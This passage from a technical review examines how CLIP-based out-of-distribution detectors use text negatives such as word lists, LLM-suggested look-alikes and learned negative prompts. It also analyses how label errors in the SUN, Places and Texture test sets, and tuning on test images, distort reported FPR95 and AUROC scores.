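Here $h(s)$ is the caption's vector, $\mu_c$ is the average image vector of class $c$, and Σ is their shared covariance matrix. The filter is meant to discard captions that are too close to a known class. In one example, it removes "a Siamese cat with blue eyes sitting on the floor" and keeps "two cats lying on a couch". However, the written rule keeps the 15% of captions with the largest $M$, which are the closest ones by this formula, so either the sign or the wording must be wrong.

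Many of these texts would count as mislabelled negatives if they were pictures. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection (Appendix)* (2023) lists "a dog with its tongue out" as a negative caption for the Greater Swiss mountain dog, and lists "airliner", which is also an ImageNet class, as a negative word for "warplane". The rank limits for words reduce this problem. Average FPR95 fell from 70.9% with the 25 closest words to 64.7% with words starting at rank 30, then rose slightly to 66.0% with words starting at rank 40.

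Before training, the method adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.016 per coordinate to each text vector, to narrow the modality gap. In 512 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 2.9. If the text vectors have length one, the noisy version has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with the original, roughly what a matching photograph would have. The noise therefore scatters the negatives in all directions, about as far from the text as the images are. Adding it reduced FPR95 for captions from 64.1% to 58.4%. The ablation doesn't test noise without any text, which would be a useful comparison because pure noise provided almost half of VOS's gain in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

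With ImageNet-1k as the known data, Park and colleagues report these FPR95 figures for CLIP-B/16:

| Text negatives | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 93.9 |
| Words | 31.7 | 58.8 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 59.6 |
| Descriptions | 33.1 | 54.7 | 72.5 | 86.0 | 61.6 |
| Captions | 29.6 | 57.1 | 66.8 | 79.3 | 58.2 |

All three kinds of text help a lot, but the baseline is very weak. Ming and colleagues obtained 29.4% with the energy score on the same kind of trained layer, though with a larger CLIP model. MCM averages 42.7% on these sets with no training, so a user who already has CLIP would do better without the layer. Captions also beat words by only about 1.3 points, which is the standard deviation of the caption result over five runs.

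The results are better on similar classes. With ImageNet-10 as the known set and ImageNet-20 as the unfamiliar one, descriptions gave an FPR95 of 3.6%, which rose to 7.2% when the sets were swapped. Jiang and colleagues report 6.0% and 13.0% for MCM. On a harder test, which splits 200 bird species into known and unfamiliar halves, the best of the three text types still accepted 80.3% of the unfamiliar birds.

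Turning the photographs into captions matters. When Park and colleagues used the photographs' own vectors as negatives instead, average AUROC fell from 85.3% to 70.7%. The photographs show known classes in full detail, most of which a caption leaves out.

### Swapping images for class names

Park and colleagues also compared text with real outlier images from the same sources. For each of four outlier collections (Texture, Places, SUN and iNaturalist), they trained once on the photographs and once on the class names. Each collection has 5,640 to 10,000 photographs but only 47 to 110 class names. With ImageNet-20 as the known data and ImageNet-10 as the unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 was 24.55% for photographs and 16.10% for names.

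The photographs did worse than using no outliers, which gave 21.49%. Much of the difference therefore comes from two unhelpful collections of photographs, iNaturalist (36.2%) and Texture (29.8%). Photographs from Places gave 13.6%, better than the 15.4% from the names of the same places. Park and colleagues also trained the layer for 300 epochs with names and 25 with photographs, to offset the difference in the number of outliers. The comparison therefore changes more than the type of outlier.

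The appendix repeats the experiment with other known classes. The table shows average FPR95 and its standard deviation across the outlier collections:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | No outliers | Photographs | Class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 21.5 | 24.6 ± 10.1 | 16.1 ± 3.1 |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 10.7 | 6.4 ± 3.0 | 9.4 ± 1.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Texture | 28.6 | 33.6 ± 12.5 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |

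Two of the averages for names differ slightly from the averages of the individual results, which are 15.9% and 21.8%, but the order stays the same. Photographs do better in the second row, so the experiment doesn't show that text is generally better. Names do give steadier results in every row, which is useful to someone who can't test several outlier collections first. This steadiness may also mean that the particular names matter little. If all texts share a large offset, the names of fifty kinds of texture and fifty kinds of place would lie fairly close together.

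Negatives can also be sampled from text. VOS fits a Gaussian to the image features of each class and draws negatives from its low-probability region. Park and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to text vectors instead, using each class's name, its synonyms and descriptions from GPT-3. With ImageNet-10 as in-distribution data and ImageNet-20 as out-of-distribution data, this reached an AUROC of 97.85% in 18 minutes. The image version took almost four hours to reach 97.77%, and it reached 91.65% when its data was cut to fit into 18 minutes. Using text therefore made VOS about 13 times faster with almost the same AUROC, though with only ten classes and an AUROC near 98%, there was little room for improvement.

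Park and colleagues attribute the success of text to its nearness to the known images. They show this nearness in a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional map of the feature space. UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbours, and the distances it shows between separate groups are unreliable, so the plot is weak evidence of how close the text is to the images.

### NegLabel: ten thousand competing words

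Jiang and colleagues use text only in scoring. Their method, NegLabel, collects tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet and measures how similar each one is to the known class names. It keeps the 10,000 least similar words as negative labels. With $s_i$ for an image's similarity to known class $i$ and $n_j$ for its similarity to negative label $j$, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

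This is the share $A/(A+B)$ that ID-like computes with learned prompts.

With so many words, a few will match a known image by chance or because they describe something else in it. NegLabel therefore divides the words into 100 groups of 100, computes $S$ for each group and averages the results.

For a worked example, take husky, beagle and poodle as the known classes again. The husky photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to them, and the wolf has 0.26, 0.23 and 0.21. Suppose every negative label has a similarity of 0.20 to both photographs. A third photograph shows the husky in a harness and has the same similarities as the first, except that the negative label "harness" reaches 0.34. The scores are:

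| Photograph | One list of 10,000 words | Average over 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.69 | 0.995 |
| Husky in a harness | 0.02 | 0.986 |
| Wolf | 0.04 | 0.81 |

When the negative words are in a single list, one word makes the husky in a harness score lower than the wolf, but splitting the list into groups means that word can distort only one of the 100 scores.

The wolf gets a lower score than the husky even though no negative label in the example describes it. The negative labels provide a fixed reference, and the wolf's best match among the known classes is only 0.06 above it, while the husky's is 0.10 above. MCM has no such reference because it compares the known classes only with one another. The reference matters for near-OOD images because the selection rule tends to exclude "wolf" itself when many of the known classes are dogs.

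In Jiang and colleagues' ablations, the average FPR95 was 25.4% for the full method, 28.2% without groups and 34.7% with 10,000 randomly chosen words. The number of words also matters:

| Words kept, least similar first | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average FPR95 | 99.2 | 46.2 | 36.1 | 25.4 | 31.7 |

The 100 most distant words are useless, while 100 random words do far better, at 45.0%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the most distant words are also far from unfamiliar images. A good negative label must be unlike the known classes but still resemble something that might appear in a photo. Lists that are too long fail because they start to include words close to the known classes.

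A simple model shows why using many words helps. Suppose each word matches a known image with probability 0.01 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.02, independently of the other words, and the detector counts the matches. With 1,000 words, a known image has about 10 matches and an unfamiliar one about 20. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images then wrongly accepts about 14% of unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200, and errors almost disappear. Real detectors do much worse than this because the words aren't independent. An image that matches "forest" will probably match "woodland" too, so the second match adds little information.

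The selection rule allows some mislabelled negatives. NegLabel judges a word by its similarity to roughly the 50th most similar of the 1,000 known classes, rather than the most similar one, so that a few unusual class names don't distort the selection. A word for a kind of dog will be rejected, since ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds, but a synonym of "tennis ball" might be accepted because few other classes are similar to it. Using the 50th most similar class still works slightly better than using the most similar one, with an FPR95 of 25.4% compared with 26.8%.

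NegLabel helps most when the known images look unusual. When the known images were sketches of the ImageNet classes, average FPR95 was 70.1% for MCM and 27.4% for NegLabel. Results are mixed when the known and unfamiliar classes are similar. With ImageNet-20 known and ImageNet-10 unfamiliar, NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 13.0% to 4.6%, but with ImageNet-100 known, it accepted 40.2% of ImageNet-10 images as known.

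The method is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the source of the words. Putting "The nice" before each label gives 25.4%, compared with 28.3% for the label alone, 36.8% for "A photo of a" and 54.0% for "A dark photo of a". Replacing the WordNet words with English Wikipedia titles gives 47.8%, which is worse than MCM. Jiang and colleagues made these comparisons on the same four test sets as their main result, so 25.4% is probably a little optimistic for new data.

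### EOE: asking a language model for look-alikes

NegLabel looks for words far from the known classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for classes that resemble them. Their method, EOE, gives GPT-3.5 the known class names and one of three prompts:

- For far-OOD detection, the language model first groups the known classes into broad categories. It then lists classes that "visually resemble these broad categories but have no direct relation" to them.
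- For near-OOD detection, it receives one class at a time and suggests "visually similar categories that are not directly related". The prompt also asks for suggestions from different domains.
- For fine-grained detection, where everything is a bird or a car, it lists other species or models "that are NOT present in my dataset".

EOE adds these names to the softmax and computes

$$S_{\text{EOE}} = \max_{i \in \text{known}} p_i - \beta \max_{k \in \text{outliers}} p_k, \qquad \beta = 0.25$$

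where $p$ is the share of each name at τ = 1. As the exponentials are almost linear at this temperature, the score mainly subtracts a quarter of the best outlier similarity from the best known similarity. That penalty contributes much of the improvement. With ImageNet-1k and 500 outlier names, FPR95 was 37.5% with β = 0 and 30.1% with β = 0.25.

The suggested names don't have to match the actual out-of-distribution classes. For ImageNet-10, the language model proposed "submarine". CLIP matched photographs of steam locomotives more closely to "submarine" than to any other available name, so EOE rejected the photographs as out-of-distribution.

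Cao and colleagues also ran the method with the actual names of the unfamiliar classes, which no real user would have. The comparison separates errors due to missing words from errors that CLIP makes even with the right words. All figures are FPR95:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | MCM | EOE | Actual names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Places | 44.7 | 30.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet-1k | Texture | 57.9 | 57.5 | 24.3 |
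| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 bird species | 100 other species | 83.6 | 74.7 | 61.2 |
| 50 dishes | 51 other dishes | 43.4 | 38.0 | 11.3 |

On the small ImageNet sets, the correct class names would almost completely solve the problem, but EOE achieves only a small part of that improvement. For birds, even a complete list of correct names leaves an FPR95 of 61.2%, so the main limit is CLIP's ability to tell the species apart. EOE also barely helps on Texture, presumably because a language model asked for look-alike classes suggests objects rather than surface patterns. NegLabel, which includes adjectives, reaches an FPR95 of 43.6% on that set.

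On the larger near-OOD sets, EOE lowered FPR95 from 88.7% to 86.0% on SSB-hard and from 79.4% to 73.6% on NINCO. These gains are modest, although look-alike names should be most useful on near-OOD sets.

Look-alikes are also more likely than distant words to be mislabelled as negatives. EOE removes suggestions that exactly match a known class name. For ImageNet-20, Cao and colleagues also removed names with a cosine similarity above 0.85 to a known name, because too many known images were rejected. Another weakness is that users must know in advance whether the unfamiliar images will be far, near or fine-grained to choose the right prompt, although using the far-OOD prompt for everything still beat MCM in most cases.

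### Long lists and mislabelled words

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, show that adding negative words without careful selection can hurt detection. They start from CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder for the absence of a class. Adding a raw list of 11,508 nouns worsened CLIPN's average FPR95 from 31.1% to 35.6%. They attribute this to words that mean nearly the same as a known class, and to the large number of words, which takes probability away from the known classes.

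Their method, outlier label exposure, turns the list into 200 vectors:

1. Fit 500 Gaussian clusters to the text vectors of the nouns and use the centre of each cluster as a prototype.
2. Keep the 50 prototypes that are furthest from the known class names.
3. Find 150 known class names at the edges of their own clusters and mix each with the nearest prototype. The known name has a random weight below one half.

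The mixed vectors from the last step lie in the gap that the earlier steps leave between the known classes and the distant prototypes. Clustering alone gave an FPR95 of 31.5% and filtering alone 32.7%, both slightly worse than CLIPN without any nouns. Together they gave 26.5%, and adding the mixed vectors lowered it to 24.1%. A mixture that is almost half "husky" could easily match a husky, but the result suggests that the benefit outweighs such errors. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool classifiers, FPR95 fell only from 54.3% to 52.6%.

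More recent methods address the same errors in other ways. NegLabel chooses words by comparing texts with texts, but its score compares texts with images, and the modality gap can make the two rankings disagree. Distance-consistent selection therefore also uses distances between texts and images to choose words. Debiased mining targets words that are listed as negatives but apply to known classes. Language models also write more of the text in some recent methods, such as the crop-based method of Lee, Chen and Wu.

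CSP, a method from 2024, instead changes the kind of text used, adding phrases that pair an adjective with a very broad noun, such as "white creature". Each phrase can match many unfamiliar things that share one property. CSP's average FPR95 is 17.5%, almost eight points better than NegLabel's.

### Does the word list contain the answers?

WordNet contains most common English nouns and adjectives, so it includes many of the class names in the test sets. If "bamboo forest" is a negative label and the test includes bamboo forests, a critic could object that the detector received the answer in advance.

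Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the list is large enough. They compare it to the usual tests of CLIP, whose training data may also have included the relevant images and words. A general dictionary seems different from a list written for the test, since a user could download it without knowing what images to expect. The defence is weaker for unfamiliar things that have no common name, such as a new product or a rare factory defect. The usual test sets contain few of these.

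A detector with the same kind of score, but with the test sets' class names as its negatives, reached an FPR95 of 14.7%, far better than NegLabel's 25.4%. Using the dictionary is therefore not equivalent to having the test names, perhaps because NegLabel drops many of them or because thousands of other words dilute their effect. But this comparison doesn't show how much of NegLabel's performance depends on the test names that remain. Measuring that would require removing them and running the method again.

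Ding and Pang come closest to this experiment. They removed all class names of the test sets from their list and still improved CLIPN by seven points, so word lists can work without exact overlap, at least with CLIPN. Near-matches may still help. FPR95 on iNaturalist was 0.9% with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, compared with 7.6% with the general nouns. Neither list contained the exact names, but ImageNet-21k probably contains more names of closely related plants.

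Local-Prompt, the crop-based method, reports an average FPR95 of 24.52% without a dictionary, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel. This shows that a detector can perform about as well without one, but it is little evidence about whether the dictionary is unfair. Local-Prompt trains on labelled photographs of the known classes, which NegLabel does not use, and the 0.9-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

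EOE's fine-grained test raises the same question, though less obviously. GPT-3.5 receives the names of 100 bird species and suggests 500 others. The 100 species that serve as unfamiliar classes come from the same well-known collection as the first 100, so the suggestions may well include many of them.

### Why "not a photo of a dog" fails

The simplest negative prompt, "not a photo of a dog", doesn't work because CLIP still embeds it close to photographs of dogs. Web captions describe what an image shows and rarely mention what is absent, so CLIP's training data contains few examples of how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

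CLIPN addresses this with its second text encoder, trained on a large additional set of images and captions. For each known class $j$, the ordinary encoder gives a share $p_j^{\text{yes}}$, and the new one gives a probability $p_j^{\text{no}}$ that the image does not show the class. The confidence that the image is known is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \left(1-p_j^{\text{no}}\right) p_j^{\text{yes}}$$

The wolf image has a share of 0.946 for husky and shares of 0.047 and 0.006 for the other two breeds. If the corresponding "no" probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the confidence is only 0.19, despite husky's large share. CLIPN's average FPR95 of 31.1% is better than MCM's but worse than that of NegLabel, which requires no training.

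In experiments for LSN, a 2024 method, learning a single vector for "not a dog" also failed. The LSN paper attributes this to the fact that too many different things are not dogs. Geometry supports this explanation, because if the vectors for a hundred kinds of non-dog were at right angles to one another, the vector closest to all of them would have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. LSN therefore learns several negative prompts for every known class.

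NegPrompt, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, learns two negative prompts that all classes share. Each consists of trained vectors followed by a class name, so 1,000 classes produce 2,000 negative texts. CoOp first learns an ordinary prompt, which then stays frozen. The loss for the negative prompts uses only images of known classes and has three terms:

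$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{known}}\left[H(U; F(x))\right] - 0.1\,\overline{\text{sim}}(\text{neg}, \text{pos}) + 0.05\,\overline{\text{sim}}(\text{neg}, \text{neg}')$$

$F(x)$ contains the softmax probabilities of the negative texts for image $x$, and the bars denote averages over prompts of the same class. The second term keeps each negative text near the ordinary prompt of its class, and the third keeps negative texts of the same class apart from each other.

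As written, the first term discourages any one negative text from standing out on a known image, but it doesn't push the negative texts away from known images as intended. The softmax runs over the negative texts alone, so the loss is smallest whenever they all match the image equally well. A similarity of 0.30 to every negative text gives the same loss as a similarity of 0.10. This makes the negative texts a steady reference for known images, much like NegLabel's distant words.

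With 16 images per class, NegPrompt reached an average FPR95 of 23.0%, compared with 28.7% for LoCoOp. Li and colleagues claim a reduction of about 28 points compared with CoOp. They report an average of 51.7% for CoOp, but its four individual results average 38.9%, so the reduction is about 16 points. A single negative prompt did slightly worse than two. Training the ordinary and negative prompts at the same time made detection much worse, with an FPR95 of 90.1%.

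Because the trained vectors work with any class name, NegPrompt can learn them from a few classes and apply them to the rest. When it trained on 100 of the 1,000 classes, FPR95 rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%. This is a practical advantage over ID-like, whose negative prompts contain no class names.

Li and colleagues also divided ImageNet itself into known and unfamiliar classes. The figures are FPR95:

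| Method | All dogs known, non-animals unfamiliar | Half of the hunting dogs known, other four-legged animals unfamiliar | Mixed common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 9.2 | 56.4 | 33.1 |
| Energy score on CLIP | 0.5 | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| CLIPN | 2.1 | 10.6 | 36.9 |
| LoCoOp | 6.3 | 61.1 | 27.8 |
| NegPrompt | 0.6 | 7.6 | 22.9 |

The middle column is close to the case of the wolf among the dogs. Most of NegPrompt's improvement over MCM there can be had by changing the scoring method, since the energy score reaches 8.4% with no negative prompts, compared with NegPrompt's 7.6%. The mixed classes provide better evidence for the negative prompts, because the energy score doesn't help there.

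### Texts written from the test images

All these methods fix their texts before testing begins. AdaNeg (2024) keeps adapting during testing by storing the features of images that look unfamiliar and using them as negatives alongside the words.

ANTS, presented at CVPR 2026, collects test images that are likely to be out-of-distribution, has a multimodal language model describe them, and uses the descriptions as negatives for later images. For near-OOD detection, ANTS finds the known classes that recent test images resemble and asks the language model for look-alikes of only those classes, whereas EOE covers every known class. ANTS's average FPR95 with ImageNet-1k is 11.20%, less than half of NegLabel's.

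ANTS works in a different setting, because it learns about the unfamiliar images from the test itself. Its figure is even lower than the 14.7% for a detector that received the actual class names. The usual tests make such learning easy, since each one presents a single collection of unfamiliar images. Once the language model has described a few photographs from Texture, those descriptions are a good guide to the remaining five thousand. A deployed system, by contrast, might receive a picture of a wolf, then a damaged photograph, and then no unfamiliar images for a week.

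In ANTS, an image's score also depends on the images that came before it. If ANTS misclassifies an odd photograph of a husky as unfamiliar, the photograph's description becomes a mislabelled negative and may cause the detector to reject later huskies. NegLabel gives an image the same score wherever it appears in the sequence, so earlier images of wolves cannot help it reject later ones.

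## Errors in the test sets and what they do to the scores

FPR95 counts every accepted image in the unfamiliar set as a mistake, so it is meaningful only if those images show none of the known classes. The usual test sets guarantee this only for categories, not for individual images. *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced the word-based method CSP, describes how researchers assembled them. They chose 50 nature-related categories from SUN, 50 categories from Places and 110 plant categories from iNaturalist, all meant not to overlap with ImageNet's classes. They drew 10,000 images at random from each selection and used Texture whole. "Wheat field" is not an ImageNet class, so it passes such a check, but a photograph of a wheat field may contain a tractor, which is an ImageNet class.

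### An audit of SUN

Bai and colleagues examined SUN because their crop-based method had done badly on it. In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they report that 145 of 400 randomly drawn SUN images (36%) belonged to an ImageNet class. Their examples include tractors, hay and ocean liners.

Errors on this scale limit how well any detector can score. Let $c$ be the share of test images that show a known class, $a$ the share of these that the detector accepts, and $b$ the share of truly unfamiliar images that it accepts. Then

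$$\text{FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

A perfect detector has $b$ = 0. If it treats the known-class images in SUN like other known-class images, it accepts 95% of them, and its FPR95 is 0.3625 × 0.95 = 34.4%. With a sample of 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for $c$ runs from about 32% to 41%, which puts this minimum FPR95 between 30% and 39%.

Several methods score far below that. CSP has an FPR95 of 13.7% on SUN, OSPCoOp 18.3% and LAPT 19.1%.

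AUROC shows the same conflict. If 36% of the "unfamiliar" images scored like ordinary known ones, each would score below a random ImageNet photograph only half the time, and the highest possible AUROC would be 0.6375 + 0.3625 × 0.5 = 81.9%. Yet Bai and colleagues report four-shot AUROCs on SUN of 91.6% for their own method and 93.2% for LoCoOp. Even if LoCoOp ranked every truly unfamiliar image below every known one, ordinary ImageNet photographs would have to outscore images like the 145 that failed the audit in at least 81% of pairs. The images that failed the audit therefore don't score like ordinary pictures of known classes.

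### A loose audit or a blind spot

One possible explanation is that the audit was too strict about what counts as unfamiliar. Bai and colleagues give no rule for how large or central an object has to be. Someone looking for errors may label a picture "hay" because of a few bales on the horizon, while most people would say it shows a field. But the floor would fall to CSP's 13.7% only if the true share of known-class images were at most 14.4%. That would require at least 87 of the 145 verdicts to be wrong, which is a lot for a simple visual check.

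The other explanation is that detectors reject known objects that appear in wide scenes. ImageNet photographs usually show the object large and near the centre, whereas a distant tractor may hardly affect CLIP's global feature. If the audit is right, CSP must reject at least 62% of the SUN images that show a known class, and OSPCoOp at least half.

Which explanation is correct matters most for methods that train on background negatives. If the audit was loose, their good results on SUN are valid, because the methods have learned that fields and water are not evidence of a known class and correctly reject photographs that show little else.

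If the detectors miss small objects, part of the improvement in their scores comes from wrongly rejecting images that contain known objects. In the 16-shot experiments by Miyai and colleagues, LoCoOp lowered FPR95 on SUN from CoOp's 28.5% to 23.4%. Rejecting another 8% of the truly unfamiliar images would produce that fall, but so would rejecting another 14% of the images with known objects. Training that moves the class prompts away from grass and sky could easily have the second effect, because a tractor that covers five of CLIP's 196 patches leaves 191 patches of background. A method that learned to find the tractor would get a worse score because the test set counts accepting that image as an error.

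Separate acceptance rates for the 145 images and the other 255 would show how much each effect contributes. Another test would be to crop the photograph to just the tractor and score it again. If the detector accepts the crop but not the whole photograph, the tractor is recognisable and the surrounding scene is causing the rejection.

The errors probably don't account for all of ID-like's poor results on SUN. In an ablation that appears to use only 100 ImageNet classes, its four-shot FPR95 on SUN was still 29.5%, although far fewer SUN images should show a known class when there are a tenth as many classes. If the errors were spread evenly over the classes, they would affect about 3.6% of the images and the floor on FPR95 would be 3.4%. A few common classes could raise that share, but hardly enough to explain all of the 29.5%. The mismatch between small crops and whole scenes remains a likely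 cause.

### *In or Out?* and NINCO

SUN is not an isolated case. In *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf and colleagues examined twelve test sets used with ImageNet and found objects from known classes in more than half the images of some of them. The share was 59.5% for Places, 25.6% for Texture and 2.5% for iNaturalist. The table adds the SUN audit and works out the floor for each set, assuming that the shares apply to the usual selections of images:

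| Test set | Images showing a known class | Floor for FPR95 | Ceiling for AUROC | A published FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% | 1.2% (LAPT) |
| SUN | 36.3% | 34.4% | 81.9% | 13.7% (CSP) |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% | 12.1% (SynOOD) |
| Texture | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% | 22.9% (SynOOD) |

The average floor is 29.4%, and many published averages are below it. Places is the most extreme case, since even untrained MCM scores 44.7% there, well below the Places floor. SynOOD's unusually good result on Places is harder to interpret, because SynOOD would have to reject about four fifths of the images that show known classes to achieve it.

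Two kinds of error contribute to these shares. A categorical error affects a whole test category, as when a set includes a category of hayfields although "hay" is a known class. Dropping the category removes the error. An incidental error affects a single photograph, such as the wheat field with a tractor, and someone has to look at the picture to find it. Choosing non-overlapping categories was not enough because it doesn't prevent incidental errors. ImageNet-Bg can have the same problem.

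*In or Out?* also compares scores before and after cleaning, which gives some evidence about the blind spot. In one example, removing the faulty images lowered FPR95 on Places from 60.5% to 37.9%. If the cleaned set is simply the old one without the 59.5% that show known classes, then

$$0.605 = 0.595\,a + 0.405 \times 0.379$$

and $a$ is 76%. The detector accepted known-class images in Places less often than the 95% it accepts from ImageNet, so scenes do seem to hide known objects to some extent. But 76% is still a clear majority. The same rate on SUN would give a floor of 27.5%, still too high for the best published results. Either newer detectors miss many more known objects, or the audit of SUN was somewhat loose as well.

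Such errors can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detector A accepts 90% of the known-class images in Places and 20% of the truly unfamiliar ones, while detector B accepts 50% and 40%. A is better on both measures, but with 59.5% of the set mislabelled, A has an FPR95 of 62% and B has 46%, so B appears better by 16 points.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this. It covers 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye for known objects. Detectors often have an FPR95 of 65% to 80% on NINCO, far worse than on the usual sets, because its classes are closer to ImageNet's. The cleaning doesn't explain the worse scores, since removing errors from Places improved the score on that set.

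A study's NINCO score also depends on how it averages the results. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, part of the pytorch-ood software library for OOD detection, the original evaluation computes a score for each class and averages those scores, while pooling all the images gives slightly different numbers. For example, if a detector accepts 80% of a class with 100 images and 20% of a class with 20 images, the class average is 50% and the pooled figure is 70%.

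Researchers still use the older sets. In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested Mambo on the same 10,000-image selections from SUN and Places, and Lee and colleagues treated both sets as sharing no classes with ImageNet. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) calls SUN "a strong candidate for out-of-distribution evaluation".

### Later relabelling and differences between collections

The known images contain errors too. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe ReImageNet, a recent project that relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found 2,597, or 5.2%, that fit none of the 1,000 classes. Until then, researchers studying OOD detection had treated the original labels as free of errors.

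These errors have little effect on FPR95. The 95% threshold rejects 2,500 validation images, so a perfect detector could reject nearly all the faulty ones and still accept every genuine known image. CLIP, however, accepted 87% of the 655 faulty images that Rozumnyi and colleagues verified. If that rate held for all 2,597 faulty images, about 340 of the rejected images would be faulty, and CLIP would accept 95.4% of the genuine images instead of 95%.

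Cleaning the labels does not remove differences between collections. A covariate shift is a change in how pictures look, such as their lighting, framing or compression, and a semantic shift is a change in what they show. A detector that responds to covariate shift can do well on a test meant to measure semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tried to separate the two by taking its unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes, and selecting classes by hand to exclude ambiguous ones. The set has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). On this set, many recent detectors turned out to respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and many of their improvements disappeared.

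Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that even NINCO and ImageNet-OOD may contain a covariate shift, because the images in those sets did not go through the process that produced ImageNet-1k. They avoid this problem by taking their own unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which divides ImageNet's own classes into known and unfamiliar ones, so both groups come from the same collection. It uses the WordNet hierarchy to find closely related classes and separate them. Huskies might be known, for example, and malamutes unfamiliar. This split makes incidental errors easier to overlook, because a photograph labelled with an unfamiliar class may also contain a known object.

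### Unlisted classes and new ones

Even a test set with no wrong labels may not measure how CLIP handles something new. Wolves, wheat fields and most of the other things in these test sets are common on the web, so CLIP's training data probably included them. Under the definition by Miyai and colleagues, they still count as out-of-distribution if the user did not list them as classes. The usual tests therefore measure how well CLIP rejects unlisted classes.

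This is the right measure for many purposes. Someone sorting photographs of dogs, for example, wants wolves removed whether or not CLIP has seen them before. But a user worried about a new kind of road vehicle or factory defect needs a different measure.

The difference probably makes the scores too optimistic for such users. CLIP's training separated photographs captioned "wolf" from those captioned "husky", so a wolf already lies some distance from the husky prompt before any negatives are added. An animal that appears in none of the captions has not been separated in this way. Its position depends on what it resembles, so it may lie among the huskies. Word-based methods work only if the word list contains a suitable name and CLIP has learned what the named thing looks like. The dispute about whether WordNet contains the test classes concerns only the first requirement.

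CLIP's broad training also complicates comparisons with ordinary classifiers. A network trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes has no labels for most of the unfamiliar objects in the test sets, while CLIP's training data may include thousands of captioned examples of them. A better score for CLIP shows the value of broad training, but not that CLIP would do better on objects absent from both models' training data. The same caution applies to classifiers with larger training sets. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, for example, has learned labels for the classes from which ImageNet-OOD draws its images.

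Images of objects that did not exist when CLIP was trained would test novelty more directly. Invented objects would also work, but generating pictures of them would bring back the risk that a detector recognises the generator.

### Tuning on the test images

Detectors have many adjustable settings, including the wording of prompts, the number of negatives and the weights in the loss. Choosing them requires some out-of-distribution images, and the ones at hand are often the test sets. Reporting the best of several settings will show some improvement even if the settings make no difference. If the average FPR95 varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five equivalent settings will look about 1.2 points better than the typical one, and the best of ten about 1.5.

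Some settings really do work better on the test sets but still fail on other images. For example, the best prompt wording differs between far-OOD and near-OOD images, so a prompt chosen on iNaturalist and SUN may work poorly on near-OOD images such as wolves.

Choosing a method's settings on the test sets can inflate its scores by a large amount. Chen and colleagues used separate validation images to decide how difficult the outliers in ATOM should be. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, choosing on the test sets would have made the same method appear 5.4 points better.

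Training directly on images from a test collection can greatly improve the score on that collection. In the ID-like ablation, negatives from SUN gave an FPR95 of 11.1% on SUN, while negatives from the other three collections gave between 22.6% and 41.5%. Bai and colleagues print such results in grey because the comparison is unfair. Choosing a prompt or a loss weight on the test sets leaks much less information but is much harder for a reader to notice.

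### Four test sets and one training run

When a test set has 10,000 images, the choice of images adds little noise to the score. At an FPR95 of 20%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. The choice of test sets matters much more, because a 10-point improvement on one of four sets moves the average by 2.5 points.

With 16 shots, LoCoOp's FPR95 was lower than CoOp's by 5.1 points on SUN, 3.6 on Places and 0.8 on Texture, but 1.5 points higher on iNaturalist, for an average reduction of 2.0 points. If these four sets were a random sample of the unfamiliar images a user might meet, the standard error of that average would be 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from an increase of 2.7 points to a reduction of 6.7. This interval understates the uncertainty, since SUN and Places both consist of scenes and are not really independent.

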